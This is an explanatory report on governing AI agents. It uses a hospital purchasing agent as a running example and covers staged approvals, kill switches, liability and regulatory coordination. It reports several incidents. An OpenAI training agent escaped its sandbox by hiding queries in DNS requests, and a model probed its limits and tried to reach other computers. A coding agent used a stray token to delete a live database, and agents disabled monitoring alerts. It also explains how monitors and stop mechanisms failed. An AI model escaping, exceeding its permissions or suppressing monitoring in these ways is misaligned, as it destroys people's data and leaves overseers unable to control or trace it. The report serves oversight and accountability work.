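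At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the hospital's agent tries to order €8,000 of sterile gloves, above its €5,000 limit. The clerk returns at 8 a.m. on Monday. The hospital could stage the order instead of holding it for 62 hours.

1. The ordering system records the current budget, stock and open orders.
2. It places the order with a right to cancel and reserves €8,000 from the budget, but pays nothing.
3. The agent carries on with other work. It may not take any step that relies on the gloves arriving and would be hard to reverse, such as cancelling another supplier's delivery.
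4. On Monday the clerk approves or refuses. After a refusal, the system cancels the order, releases the money and reverses any changes that depended on it, starting with the latest.

The restriction in the third step matters because the agent will take about 170 more actions before Monday. Without the restriction, refusing one order could mean undoing a weekend's work, some of it already sent to other companies. The hospital can restore its own database records, but it needs a supplier's agreement to return goods, so the fourth step works only if the hospital has arranged cancellation terms beforehand.

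Whether staging is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay and the cost of reversal. Let D be the cost of waiting for an order that the clerk would have approved, R the cost of reversing one that the clerk refuses, and q the chance of refusal. Staging is cheaper on average if

q × R < (1 − q) × D

Waiting until Monday might force the wards to buy €240 worth of extra supplies from an expensive local shop. If the clerk refuses 5% of such orders, waiting costs an average of 0.95 × €240 = €228. The cost of staging depends on the product and how far the order has progressed by Monday.

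| Situation on Monday | Cost of reversal | Average cost of staging | Staging is cheaper if refusals are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier hasn't sent the gloves | €400 | €20 | 37.5% |
| The gloves are on their way and must come back | €1,600 | €80 | 13% |
| The supplier made them to order and won't take them back | €8,000 | €400 | 2.9% |

These figures are invented, but they show why one rule for all orders above €5,000 would be wasteful. The hospital should stage orders for ordinary gloves and wait for approval before buying anything made to order.

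The same arithmetic shows when reversibility, which the agencies prefer, is worth paying for. If a supplier offered free returns for 2% more, the hospital would pay €160 to avoid a possible €1,600 loss. On average, that saves money only if the clerk refuses more than 10% of orders. Paying the extra is sensible during an agent's first months, when nobody knows the refusal rate. If a year of records showed a rate of 5%, it would be hard to justify on cost alone.

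Staging may also lead the clerk to let a doubtful order stand, because refusing a staged order incurs a visible cancellation fee, whereas refusing one before it is placed costs nothing. The hospital could charge these fees to a separate budget so that they don't count against the clerk.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Rolling back one order does little good if the agent keeps placing bad ones. To stop the agent, the hospital has to detect the problem, somebody must have the authority to act, the mechanism for stopping it must lie outside the agent, and there must be a safe state to stop in. In a September 2026 incident, OpenAI detected a problem with an agent but still took hours to stop the agent.

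On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of an article from blog posts and biographical details. OpenAI had not authorised it to use the live internet. According to 罗's commentary, when ordinary searches failed, the agent found that it could send questions to a public chatbot by hiding them in DNS requests, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses, and receive answers the same way. It tested the channel by asking for the capital of France.

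Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

Detection took 12 minutes, and stopping the run took about 150. Under a rule OpenAI had set in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary was false. If that rule covered the September alert, the run went on for about two hours too long. According to 罗, the team was confused about whether to pause. The written rule evidently didn't settle who should act when the automatic stop failed.

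The 12-minute figure also makes the monitoring look better than it was. 罗 reports that the monitoring had failed to flag earlier attempts to reach outside services in this way, and that the system for spotting unusual DNS traffic didn't cover this training environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the improvements OpenAI made after the July attack on Hugging Face had proved insufficient.

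OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Stan, OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. A monitoring model examines the actions and reasoning of the model in training. Depending on the severity of what it finds, it raises an alert or pauses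 the job directly by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions.

This mechanism doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, which is important because some agents treat restrictions as obstacles. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI model built for long tasks kept probing its surroundings after it hit a limit, whereas earlier systems tended to give up. Such a model might ignore an instruction to stop, but it can't produce its next step if the software doesn't run the model.

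Control Room could have ended the run in the September incident within a minute of the alert if it had replaced the automatic stop that failed. It would have saved little time if the alert had still needed a human decision, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the run. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily end a program that the agent has already started, or recall a message it has sent. Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for the hospital's slow-moving agent, but a coding agent can delete a database in less time.

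Who should have the authority to shut down an AI system is also a political question. Stan describes two bills in the US Congress, one that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down, and another that would leave control of the switch with the companies. California's governor has also ordered officials to advance a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres, and a company may not control all of them.

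A hospital has an easier task, since it can withdraw the agent's access to its own ordering and payment systems. It should let any clerk on duty do this without asking a manager, but require a manager's agreement to restart the agent. A mistaken stop usually delays work by only a few hours, while a clerk who needs permission at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning. The hospital should also rehearse the procedure and check whether payments the agent had already scheduled still go out after it has stopped.

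### When stopping causes harm

A mistaken stop is sometimes much worse than a few lost hours. Suppose the hospital lets its agent order blood, against the six agencies' advice. The operating schedule changes, so the agent cancels Tuesday's delivery of red blood cells to replace it with a larger one. Before it can place the new order, a monitor flags an unrelated payment for gloves and halts the agent. The hospital then doesn't have enough blood on Tuesday, even though the agent made no mistake with the blood.

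The easiest fix is to change the order of the steps. If the agent must confirm the new delivery before it cancels the old one, a halt between the two steps leaves the hospital with too much blood, which is wasteful but safer than too little. The ordering system can enforce this by blocking the cancellation of a critical delivery until a replacement exists.

When an agent is stopped partway through a task, a person or a simple program should finish the task. Letting the agent finish is more dangerous, because the stop may be a response to somebody taking control of it. The blood-ordering system needs to keep its own list of unfinished work for whoever takes over, since an agent that has misread its task may also describe it wrongly. Staff also have to remember how to order blood by hand.

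The hospital can also stop less than the whole agent. A monitor might compare the harm that stopping would prevent, H, with the harm that stopping would cause, S. If p is the chance that the alert is genuine, stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > S

In the earlier monitoring example, one alert in 26 was genuine. If suspending glove orders costs €50, doing so after an alert is worthwhile only when the threatened loss exceeds €1,300. If the only switch also interrupts blood orders, and using it costs €2,000 on average, the threatened loss has to exceed €52,000. Separate switches therefore let the hospital act on much weaker evidence. However, if an alert suggests that someone has stolen the agent's credentials, the hospital should withdraw all of them and have staff take over the critical orders.

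The control system itself can fail. OpenAI designed Control Room to refuse all requests for model output after a breakdown or tampering, until it recovers. This suits research, where a stalled job wastes time and money. A hospital that used this design for every purchase would stop ordering blood whenever its control system crashed. During a crash, it could instead refuse payments and new suppliers but let a fixed program reorder the usual quantities of critical supplies. It could also keep a few days of spare stock where shelf life allows. The six agencies recommend both stopping when uncertain and keeping some functions running after a failure. They don't rank the two, so the hospital has to decide which applies to each product.

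### Starting again

Restarting carries its own risks. An OpenAI status report describes an outage caused by ordinary automation, not an AI agent. A protective mechanism had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. Changes based on outdated information built up during the pause and all ran at once when it ended, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. If the hospital halted its agent for six hours, about 17 actions could be waiting. A person or program should check each one against current stock and prices before it runs, because a clerk may already have ordered the gloves by phone.

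A gradual restart limits the damage if the repair was incomplete. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research computing jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. OpenAI also suspended staff access to the model that kept probing its limits. It studied the failures, added tests based on them and rebuilt parts of the monitoring before restoring access with restrictions.

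OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began connecting to its owner's other computers. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' computers. Replaying known failures is a necessary test, but it reveals little about whether the monitoring would catch new kinds of failure, and the September agent got out through an environment that the relevant monitor didn't cover. Before the hospital restarts its agent, it should therefore replay the original mistake and also plant a different one in each system the agent can reach, to see whether anyone notices.

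## Who answers for what an agent does

After a hospital repairs and restarts its purchasing agent, somebody still has to explain the mistake to the people it harmed, and somebody may have to pay them. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a punishment. Both depend on traceability, the ability to work out from evidence which action caused the harm and who made that action possible.

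Explanation, accountability and compensation can fail separately. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. Until then, the company couldn't explain the breach because it didn't know about it. It then took about another month to tell the Australian government, which was a failure of accountability. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, so there may be little damage to compensate, but its officials still had to investigate.

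Demands for an explanation can also come months before any claim for money. In August, a coalition of US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to account for the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California didn't sue until November.

### One wrong order and five parties

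Suppose the hospital's usual suture is out of stock, and the agent finds a €40 substitute that the supplier's catalogue lists as equivalent. The hospital requires approval for any substitute used in surgery, and a purchasing clerk approves this one. The suture dissolves too quickly and a patient's wound reopens. One company trained the model, and another, the agent vendor, built the purchasing software around it.

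| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its models sometimes treat similar products as interchangeable | Published how often this happens. It never saw the order |
| Agent vendor | The agent compares catalogue descriptions, not technical data | Made the agent compare how long each suture lasts |
| Hospital | Purchasing clerks have no surgical training | Sent these requests to an operating theatre nurse |
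| Clerk | The screen showed a regular supplier, €40 and the word "equivalent" | Asked a surgeon, though nothing on the screen suggested a reason to |
| Supplier | The two sutures dissolve at different rates | Corrected the catalogue |

The supplier had the decisive fact, and the hospital probably had the easiest way to catch the error. The clerk was closest to the order but knew the least about sutures. Several of these parties can be responsible at once. A contract can shift the cost between them, for example by requiring the vendor to reimburse the hospital, but the hospital still owes the patient an explanation.

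Real incidents involve similar chains. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with its credentials. It found a token for the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the database. An account that blames only the agent leaves out Cursor, which built it, Anthropic, which trained the model, whoever left the token in the file, and the cloud provider, which accepted the token for a deletion.

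Organisations that use agents haven't settled how to divide responsibility for them. In September, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published interviews with 25 organisations. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of them gave agents unlimited autonomy, but responsibility between organisations remained an open problem. The researchers had contacted 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk may be more careful than the rest.

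### Whether a named person should answer for every agent

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so one proposal is to have a named human answer for each agent. When five parties are behind an order, each can point to another, and the patient may spend months finding out whom to ask. Naming one person ends that search and gives that person a reason to examine the agent's limits before anything goes wrong. Singapore's framework calls for meaningful human accountability, and *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies, makes oversight and ownership one of its four principles. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

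Organisations may name the wrong person as accountable. If the hospital names the clerk, the clerk takes the blame for a catalogue error, a badly designed comparison and a manager's choice of approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Human reviewers miss many dangerous actions even when they are fresh, so naming one might change who gets blamed without preventing many errors. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people who approve requests out of habit also undermine the accountability that their approval was supposed to provide.

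Defenders of human responsibility can reply that responsibility should rest with whoever controls the agent's design, limits and deployment. Brinsa expects it to fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In the suture case, that would mainly be the vendor and the managers who chose a clerk to judge surgical supplies.

This is fairer to the clerk, but it brings back the patient's original problem, because several parties controlled some part of the agent. The hospital could solve both problems by separating accountability from liability. The purchasing manager would be the named person, with a duty to find out what happened, explain it and correct it. Liability would depend on what each party controlled, so the clerk would answer only for approvals they could realistically judge given the screen and the workload.

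To check that it has named the right person, the hospital can ask whether that person could have changed the agent's limits or switched it off last week without anyone's permission. A manager who sets the limits for all 50 agents could reasonably answer for all of them, but one who only signs a form once a year could not.

### Records that link an action to a person

Dividing responsibility by control requires evidence of who controlled what when the agent placed the order. In February 2026 NIST published a draft concept paper on the identity records this would take, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to trace an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can plausibly deny having authorised an action. They mostly pose questions, but they propose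 linking users to the agents that act for them, logging actions under the agent's own identity, and tracking where prompts and data came from.

For the suture, a useful record would contain the following.

| Link | What to log | Entry for the suture |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool, item, amount, time and result | One box of substitute sutures, €40, day 17 at 14:10 |
| Agent | Its own identity, and any agent that gave it the task | Purchasing agent 12, working alone |
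| Configuration | The model, code, instructions and notes in use | The model version installed on day 15 |
| Permission | The rule that applied, who set it and when it expires | Surgical substitutes need approval. The purchasing manager set this rule |
| Person | Who assigned the task, who approved the action and what they saw | The clerk approved after nine seconds |
| Source data | A copy of the information the agent relied on | The catalogue page, with the word "equivalent" |

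Each row can change who is held responsible. Without the saved catalogue page, the supplier could correct the entry the next day and the error would look like the agent's. The record of the screen shows that the clerk had little to read; without it, the nine seconds might suggest carelessness.

The configuration is easy to lose because vendors change their software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to facts that other systems can verify, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity at every critical operation. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, the hospital could tell from the log which model placed the order. The signature wouldn't cover the agent's notes, though, so the hospital would have to save those too.

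Shared logins break the link between an action and a person. If the agent orders with the clerk's password, the ordering system records that the clerk placed the order. NIST warns against this practice and against permanent access keys, which don't prove identity because anyone who obtains one can use it. NIST and the six cybersecurity agencies want each agent to have its own credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. Much of the technology already exists. The OAuth 2.0 standard, for example, lets people grant a program limited access without handing over their password. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes research on delegation that lets people restrict an agent's permissions while preserving a chain of accountability.

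NIST has not yet turned its questions into guidelines. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still lists the February paper on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, along with an online hub that has a summary of the comments. The centre now takes feedback continuously. In October, NIST followed its August blog post with a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples.

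The project will at first cover only agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control over them. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it won't yet help the hospital if a supplier starts using its own agent to answer enquiries. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect. The hospital needn't wait for the guide before writing the table's six rows into its contract with the vendor, who will have less reason to agree after an injury.

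### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices and the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of violating California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares.

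California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. California still has to prove these allegations.

OpenAI's liability may depend largely on whether it should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair objection to being the only defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that it was surprised, since a problem known across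 the industry is easier to foresee. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting by the number of people misled, for example, could produce a much larger total. The other orders the state is requesting could matter far more than the penalties. They would require OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the alleged violations.

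The case may be of little help in dividing responsibility for the hospital's suture, because a single company, OpenAI, trained the models, built the test and ran the agents. The complaint's point about records applies more widely. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can do that, investigators may lack evidence of the actions they most need to trace.

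### Negligence and product liability

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts think US law may not cover rogue agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open."

Part of the difficulty is that negligence law asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. One test that US courts use compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

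B < P × L

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 20 surgical substitutes a month, and one in 1,000 would injure a patient at a cost of €50,000. The expected harm is 20 × 0.001 × €50,000 = €1,000 a month. A nurse who spends five minutes checking each request costs about €67 a month and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, which prevents €900 of expected harm, so the hospital would be negligent not to use one. If a second nurse cost another €67 and caught half of the dangerous requests that remained, that would prevent only €50 more, and the hospital could reasonably do without the second check.

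The hospital would still injure a patient about once every 42 years, and 1,000 hospitals with the same agent would injure about 24 a year. None of those patients could show negligence under this test. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful.

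The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, which gives companies a good reason to keep records.

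The patient with the reopened wound could therefore sue the agent vendor, and possibly the model developer as the maker of a component. Winning would still be difficult, because the vendor could argue that its agent worked as designed and that the supplier's catalogue was wrong. The directive also wouldn't help the hospital recover its financial losses, since only individuals can claim and the covered harms are mainly injury and damage to private property or data. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on carelessness.

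Court rulings on agents are scarce, and the most relevant recent decision concerns a search engine. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI-generated search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves. A summary doesn't place orders, so the ruling might not extend to agents. But a vendor that blamed the clerk for approving the suture would be making a similar argument, and the ruling suggests a court might reject it.

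### When a public body's agent makes the decision

Compensation is often the wrong remedy when a government makes a mistake. A person who wrongly loses a housing benefit, for example, wants it back. In many countries, administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions and provide a way to appeal, whether an official, a simple program or an agent did the work.

Agents make the duties harder to carry out. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, notes that a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries instead of directing each step. The official who signs a refusal may therefore not know which step produced it. The group's members, who come from several governments and write in their own names, argue that agents could bring real value to public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements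 needed to govern them.

Someone who asks why an agency refused a claim needs to know which rule it applied, which facts it relied on and how to dispute them. A complete log with 2,000 lines of tool calls would be little help. The agency also shouldn't accept the AI agent's own explanation without checking it against the record. If no official can give a reason and the record doesn't contain one, the agency should withdraw the decision and make it again.

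The public hospital faces a similar problem, because EU procurement law requires a public body that runs a formal tender to tell a losing bidder, on request, why it lost. Suppose the agent marked one supplier down because of a wrong note about late deliveries. Telling the supplier only that the agent ranked it third would be useless. The hospital would need to say that it recorded three late deliveries in May, so that the supplier could produce the signed delivery notes and show that the record was wrong.

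Appeals need a human reviewer who can change the result and who doesn't just ask the same model again. Even then, they correct only the mistakes that people complain about. If an agency's agent decides 10,000 claims a month, wrongly refuses 200 and one in ten of those people appeals, the other 180 go without money they are owed. Some may be too ill to appeal or assume that the computer was right.

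Cressman's playbook calls for an accessible audit trail, which would help here. It also says that small teams may be unable to meet all its goals, and should document the gaps and plan to close them. That advice is sensible for an agent that helps people fill in forms, but an agency whose agent refuses claims must provide reasons and appeals from the start, because the people it refuses already have a right to both.

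Good records can let one appeal correct many decisions. Suppose 150 of the 200 wrong refusals came from one outdated income limit in the agent's notes. The first successful appeal would reveal the error, and the agency could search its logs for every decision that used that note and reopen all 150 claims without waiting for anyone else to complain.

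## How governments could coordinate across policy domains

An agency that finds an outdated income limit in its AI agent's notes can reopen the decisions that relied on it. If the mistake came from the vendor's software, other agencies that bought the same software may be refusing claims for the same reason, and perhaps nobody has a duty to tell them. One AI agent can also fall under several authorities. The hospital's purchasing agent handles patients' names, public money, medical products and bank payments, each of which has its own regulator.

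### Coordination, harmonised rules and a single regulator

A policy domain is an area of government with its own laws and regulators, such as data protection or medicines. Coordination means that authorities in different domains share information and make their requirements compatible, while each keeps its own powers. Harmonisation goes further, because legislators write one requirement that applies in every domain. Creating a single AI regulator transfers those authorities' powers to one body.

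Coordinating regulators might agree on one format for the hospital agent's activity log that meets all their requirements. A harmonised rule would set one retention period for the log in law, and a single AI regulator would inspect the log.

Governments can harmonise rules, centralise enforcement or coordinate regulators without doing the other two. The EU's AI Act harmonises rules across 27 countries but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, often several in one country. The UK has no general AI law, but four of its regulators coordinate through a forum. Even a country with a single AI regulator would need that regulator to coordinate with the authorities that oversee medicines, banking and public spending.

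### Seven policy domains and one purchasing agent

| Policy domain | Work that falls under it | What an authority might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Reading the operating schedule, which contains patients' names | Did the agent need the names, and how long does the hospital keep them? |
| Public procurement | Choosing suppliers and placing orders | Did the hospital split a purchase to avoid a formal tender? |
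| Medical products | Substituting one suture for another | Was the substitute safe and lawful to sell, and did anyone report the injury? |
| Cyber security | Logging in to the ordering and payment systems | Could an attacker take over the agent? |
| Payments | Paying invoices | Who authorised a payment that a forged email prompted? |
| Competition | Collecting quotes, perhaps from suppliers' own pricing agents | Did the agent pass one supplier's price to another? |
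| Employment | Measuring how carefully clerks review orders | Did the hospital tell the clerks, and may it discipline them on this evidence? |

Some of the hospital's internal controls therefore have a legal purpose too. The shared budget, for example, helps the hospital comply with procurement law as well as save money. EU law requires a hospital to hold a formal tender for purchases above roughly €200,000, and forbids it to split a purchase to stay below that figure. Without the shared budget, the hospital's 50 agents could order €450,000 worth of gloves in a week with no approval.

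The AI Act's high-risk list probably leaves out the purchasing agent, but its employment category includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the hospital used AI to score the clerks' approvals, that scoring tool could be high-risk even though the agent spending the money probably isn't.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a shop's customer assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and issues refunds. All four of the forum's member regulators could be involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection, would look at the assistant's use of customer data, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would look at how it handles refunds. If the assistant recommended store credit or insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA)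 rules could apply. If it searched other shops' websites, it might count as a search service under the UK's online safety law, which would involve the communications regulator, Ofcom.

Adding a small function to an agent can bring it under another regulator. When the hospital gives its agent a payment tool in the second week, it should review its legal obligations as well as the security settings.

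### A gap, an overlap and a conflict

There may be no regulator that would check how the agent decides that two sutures are equivalent. Medical device law governs the suture and its manufacturer, but the agent isn't a medical device, because its purpose is to buy supplies, not to treat patients. Procurement law is mainly about treating suppliers fairly, and the AI Act's strictest rules don't cover ordinary purchasing. The hospital still has a general duty to provide safe care, and a court can award damages after an injury, but none of the seven authorities has an obvious reason to test the comparison before a patient gets hurt.

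Overlaps are easier to see. Suppose an attacker steals the agent's credentials and downloads the operating schedule. EU data protection law would normally require the hospital to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach. If the hospital also falls under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, it must send a second authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It should also phone the bank. The same few people may have to write these reports while changing the passwords. The duplication has some value, because the data protection authority wants to know which patients the theft affects, while the second authority wants to know whether more hospitals are at risk.

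The ICO's own requirements for the agent's log conflict. According to DRCF, the ICO's rules require traceable logs and also data minimisation, which means using only the personal data a purpose requires. The hospital's 50 agents generate about 100,000 log entries a month, so keeping them for six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would mean storing about 600,000. But under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person may be able to sue up to ten years after a product went on the market, and longer for some slow-developing injuries. Keeping ten years of entries as evidence would mean storing about 12 million.

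Most of this conflict disappears if the log contains no patients' names. The hospital could replace each name with a code, store the key in a separate system and delete the key after a year unless somebody has complained. The clerk's name is also personal data, but it is harder to remove because the hospital needs it to establish who approved what. The AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum, but that doesn't determine how many months the hospital should keep the log. The regulators concerned could recommend a period in a page of joint advice.

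### Six ways to coordinate

Comparing seven regulators' requirements pair by pair would take a long time, because there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If each regulator compared its requirements with a common baseline instead, there would be only seven comparisons. Most pairs will never conflict over a purchasing agent, so 21 overstates the work, but the number grows quickly as agents take on more kinds of task.

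| Option | Who decides | What authorities share | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead body with a common vocabulary and baseline | One agency, after consulting the others | Definitions and minimum controls | The baseline comes late or is too general to apply |
| Sector rules built on that baseline | Each sector's regulator | The baseline, with additions for the sector | Regulators interpret it differently or leave agents out |
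| Joint guidance | The regulators that sign it | An agreed answer to a particular problem | It goes out of date, or the regulator with the conflicting rule never signed |
| A standing forum of regulators | Each member, under its own law | Research, early warnings and expertise | Members talk without deciding, and some regulators don't belong |
| One channel for incident reports | The body that receives the reports | Facts about failures | Organisations report late, or nobody investigates |
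| Public procurement terms | Government buyers | Contract clauses | Vendors with few public customers ignore them |

Governments can combine these options, and the hospital would benefit from several. Real attempts at each show where the difficulties lie.

### NIST's initiative and the missing overlays

The United States has an obvious candidate for a lead body in NIST, whose voluntary AI framework many organisations already use. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on agents, together with the National Science Foundation and other agencies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars:

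1. industry-led standards for agents, and US leadership in international standards bodies;
2. open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains;
3. research on the security and identity of agents.

CAISI also planned to hold listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, which Pillsbury lists as financial services, health care and education. The sessions could show where a common baseline needs sector-specific additions. But because they focus on what stops organisations from adopting agents, they could miss ways that agents hurt people. A hospital manager, for example, might complain about slow security approvals without mentioning harm to patients.

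So far the initiative has produced more consultation than guidance. The blog posts and comment summary on agent identity do not yet give hospitals a finished list of controls.

NIST's security overlays could supply one. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the result as fully specified. For the hospital, an overlay could turn "limit the agent's access" into numbered requirements that an auditor can check. A health regulator could then add a requirement about surgical substitutes without rewriting the rest.

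NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, in January 2026. When it updated its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026, it still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. In the same update, NIST announced a new project name with the term "super intelligence" (SI), which the OCC now also uses. NIST left its older documents unchanged, so an American hospital's contract could now cite one NIST document about AI and another about SI that cover the same software.

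Vocabulary is a problem elsewhere too. Gekker and colleagues list harmonised terminology as one of the foundations AI security needs, and the DRCF says in its paper that it isn't trying to agree on a definition of agentic AI for its four members.

Regulators also need to measure the same things. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, find that many existing evaluation methods are ill-suited to agents and call for a research roadmap on measurement. Without common measures, a shared limit such as "no more than one serious error a month" would mean little. A payments regulator might count a duplicate payment as serious even if the agent recovered the money the next day, while a health regulator might not count it at all.

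Sector regulators don't yet have a baseline to build on. The joint guidance for US banks leaves out AI agents, so it was reasonable for the OCC to publish its own framework without waiting. But two banks with identical agents may now face different questions because different agencies supervise them.

### Joint guidance and the UK forum

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly advised organisations on AI agents, showing that authorities in different countries can agree on a text. But all six do the same kind of work, so none had to object that longer logs could threaten patients' privacy. Joint guidance from agencies with different duties is harder to write but more useful.

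The EU has some experience coordinating across policy domains. In June 2025, its AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group published joint answers on how the AI Act fits with medical device law. These help a company that puts AI into a scanner, but not with the purchasing agent, which isn't a medical device. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board also said in 2025 that they were working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law. Those guidelines would be a natural place to settle how long to keep an agent's logs.

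The UK forum is a good test of what regulators can achieve while keeping separate powers. When it asked for views on agents in autumn 2025, respondents wanted regulators to clarify who is legally responsible when several regimes apply. Some saw a tension between laws that require human control and agents that need less of it. Industry respondents said it is difficult to follow every step a group of agents takes, and preferred oversight of outputs and outcomes. In April 2026 the forum reported that firms also wanted rules tied to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

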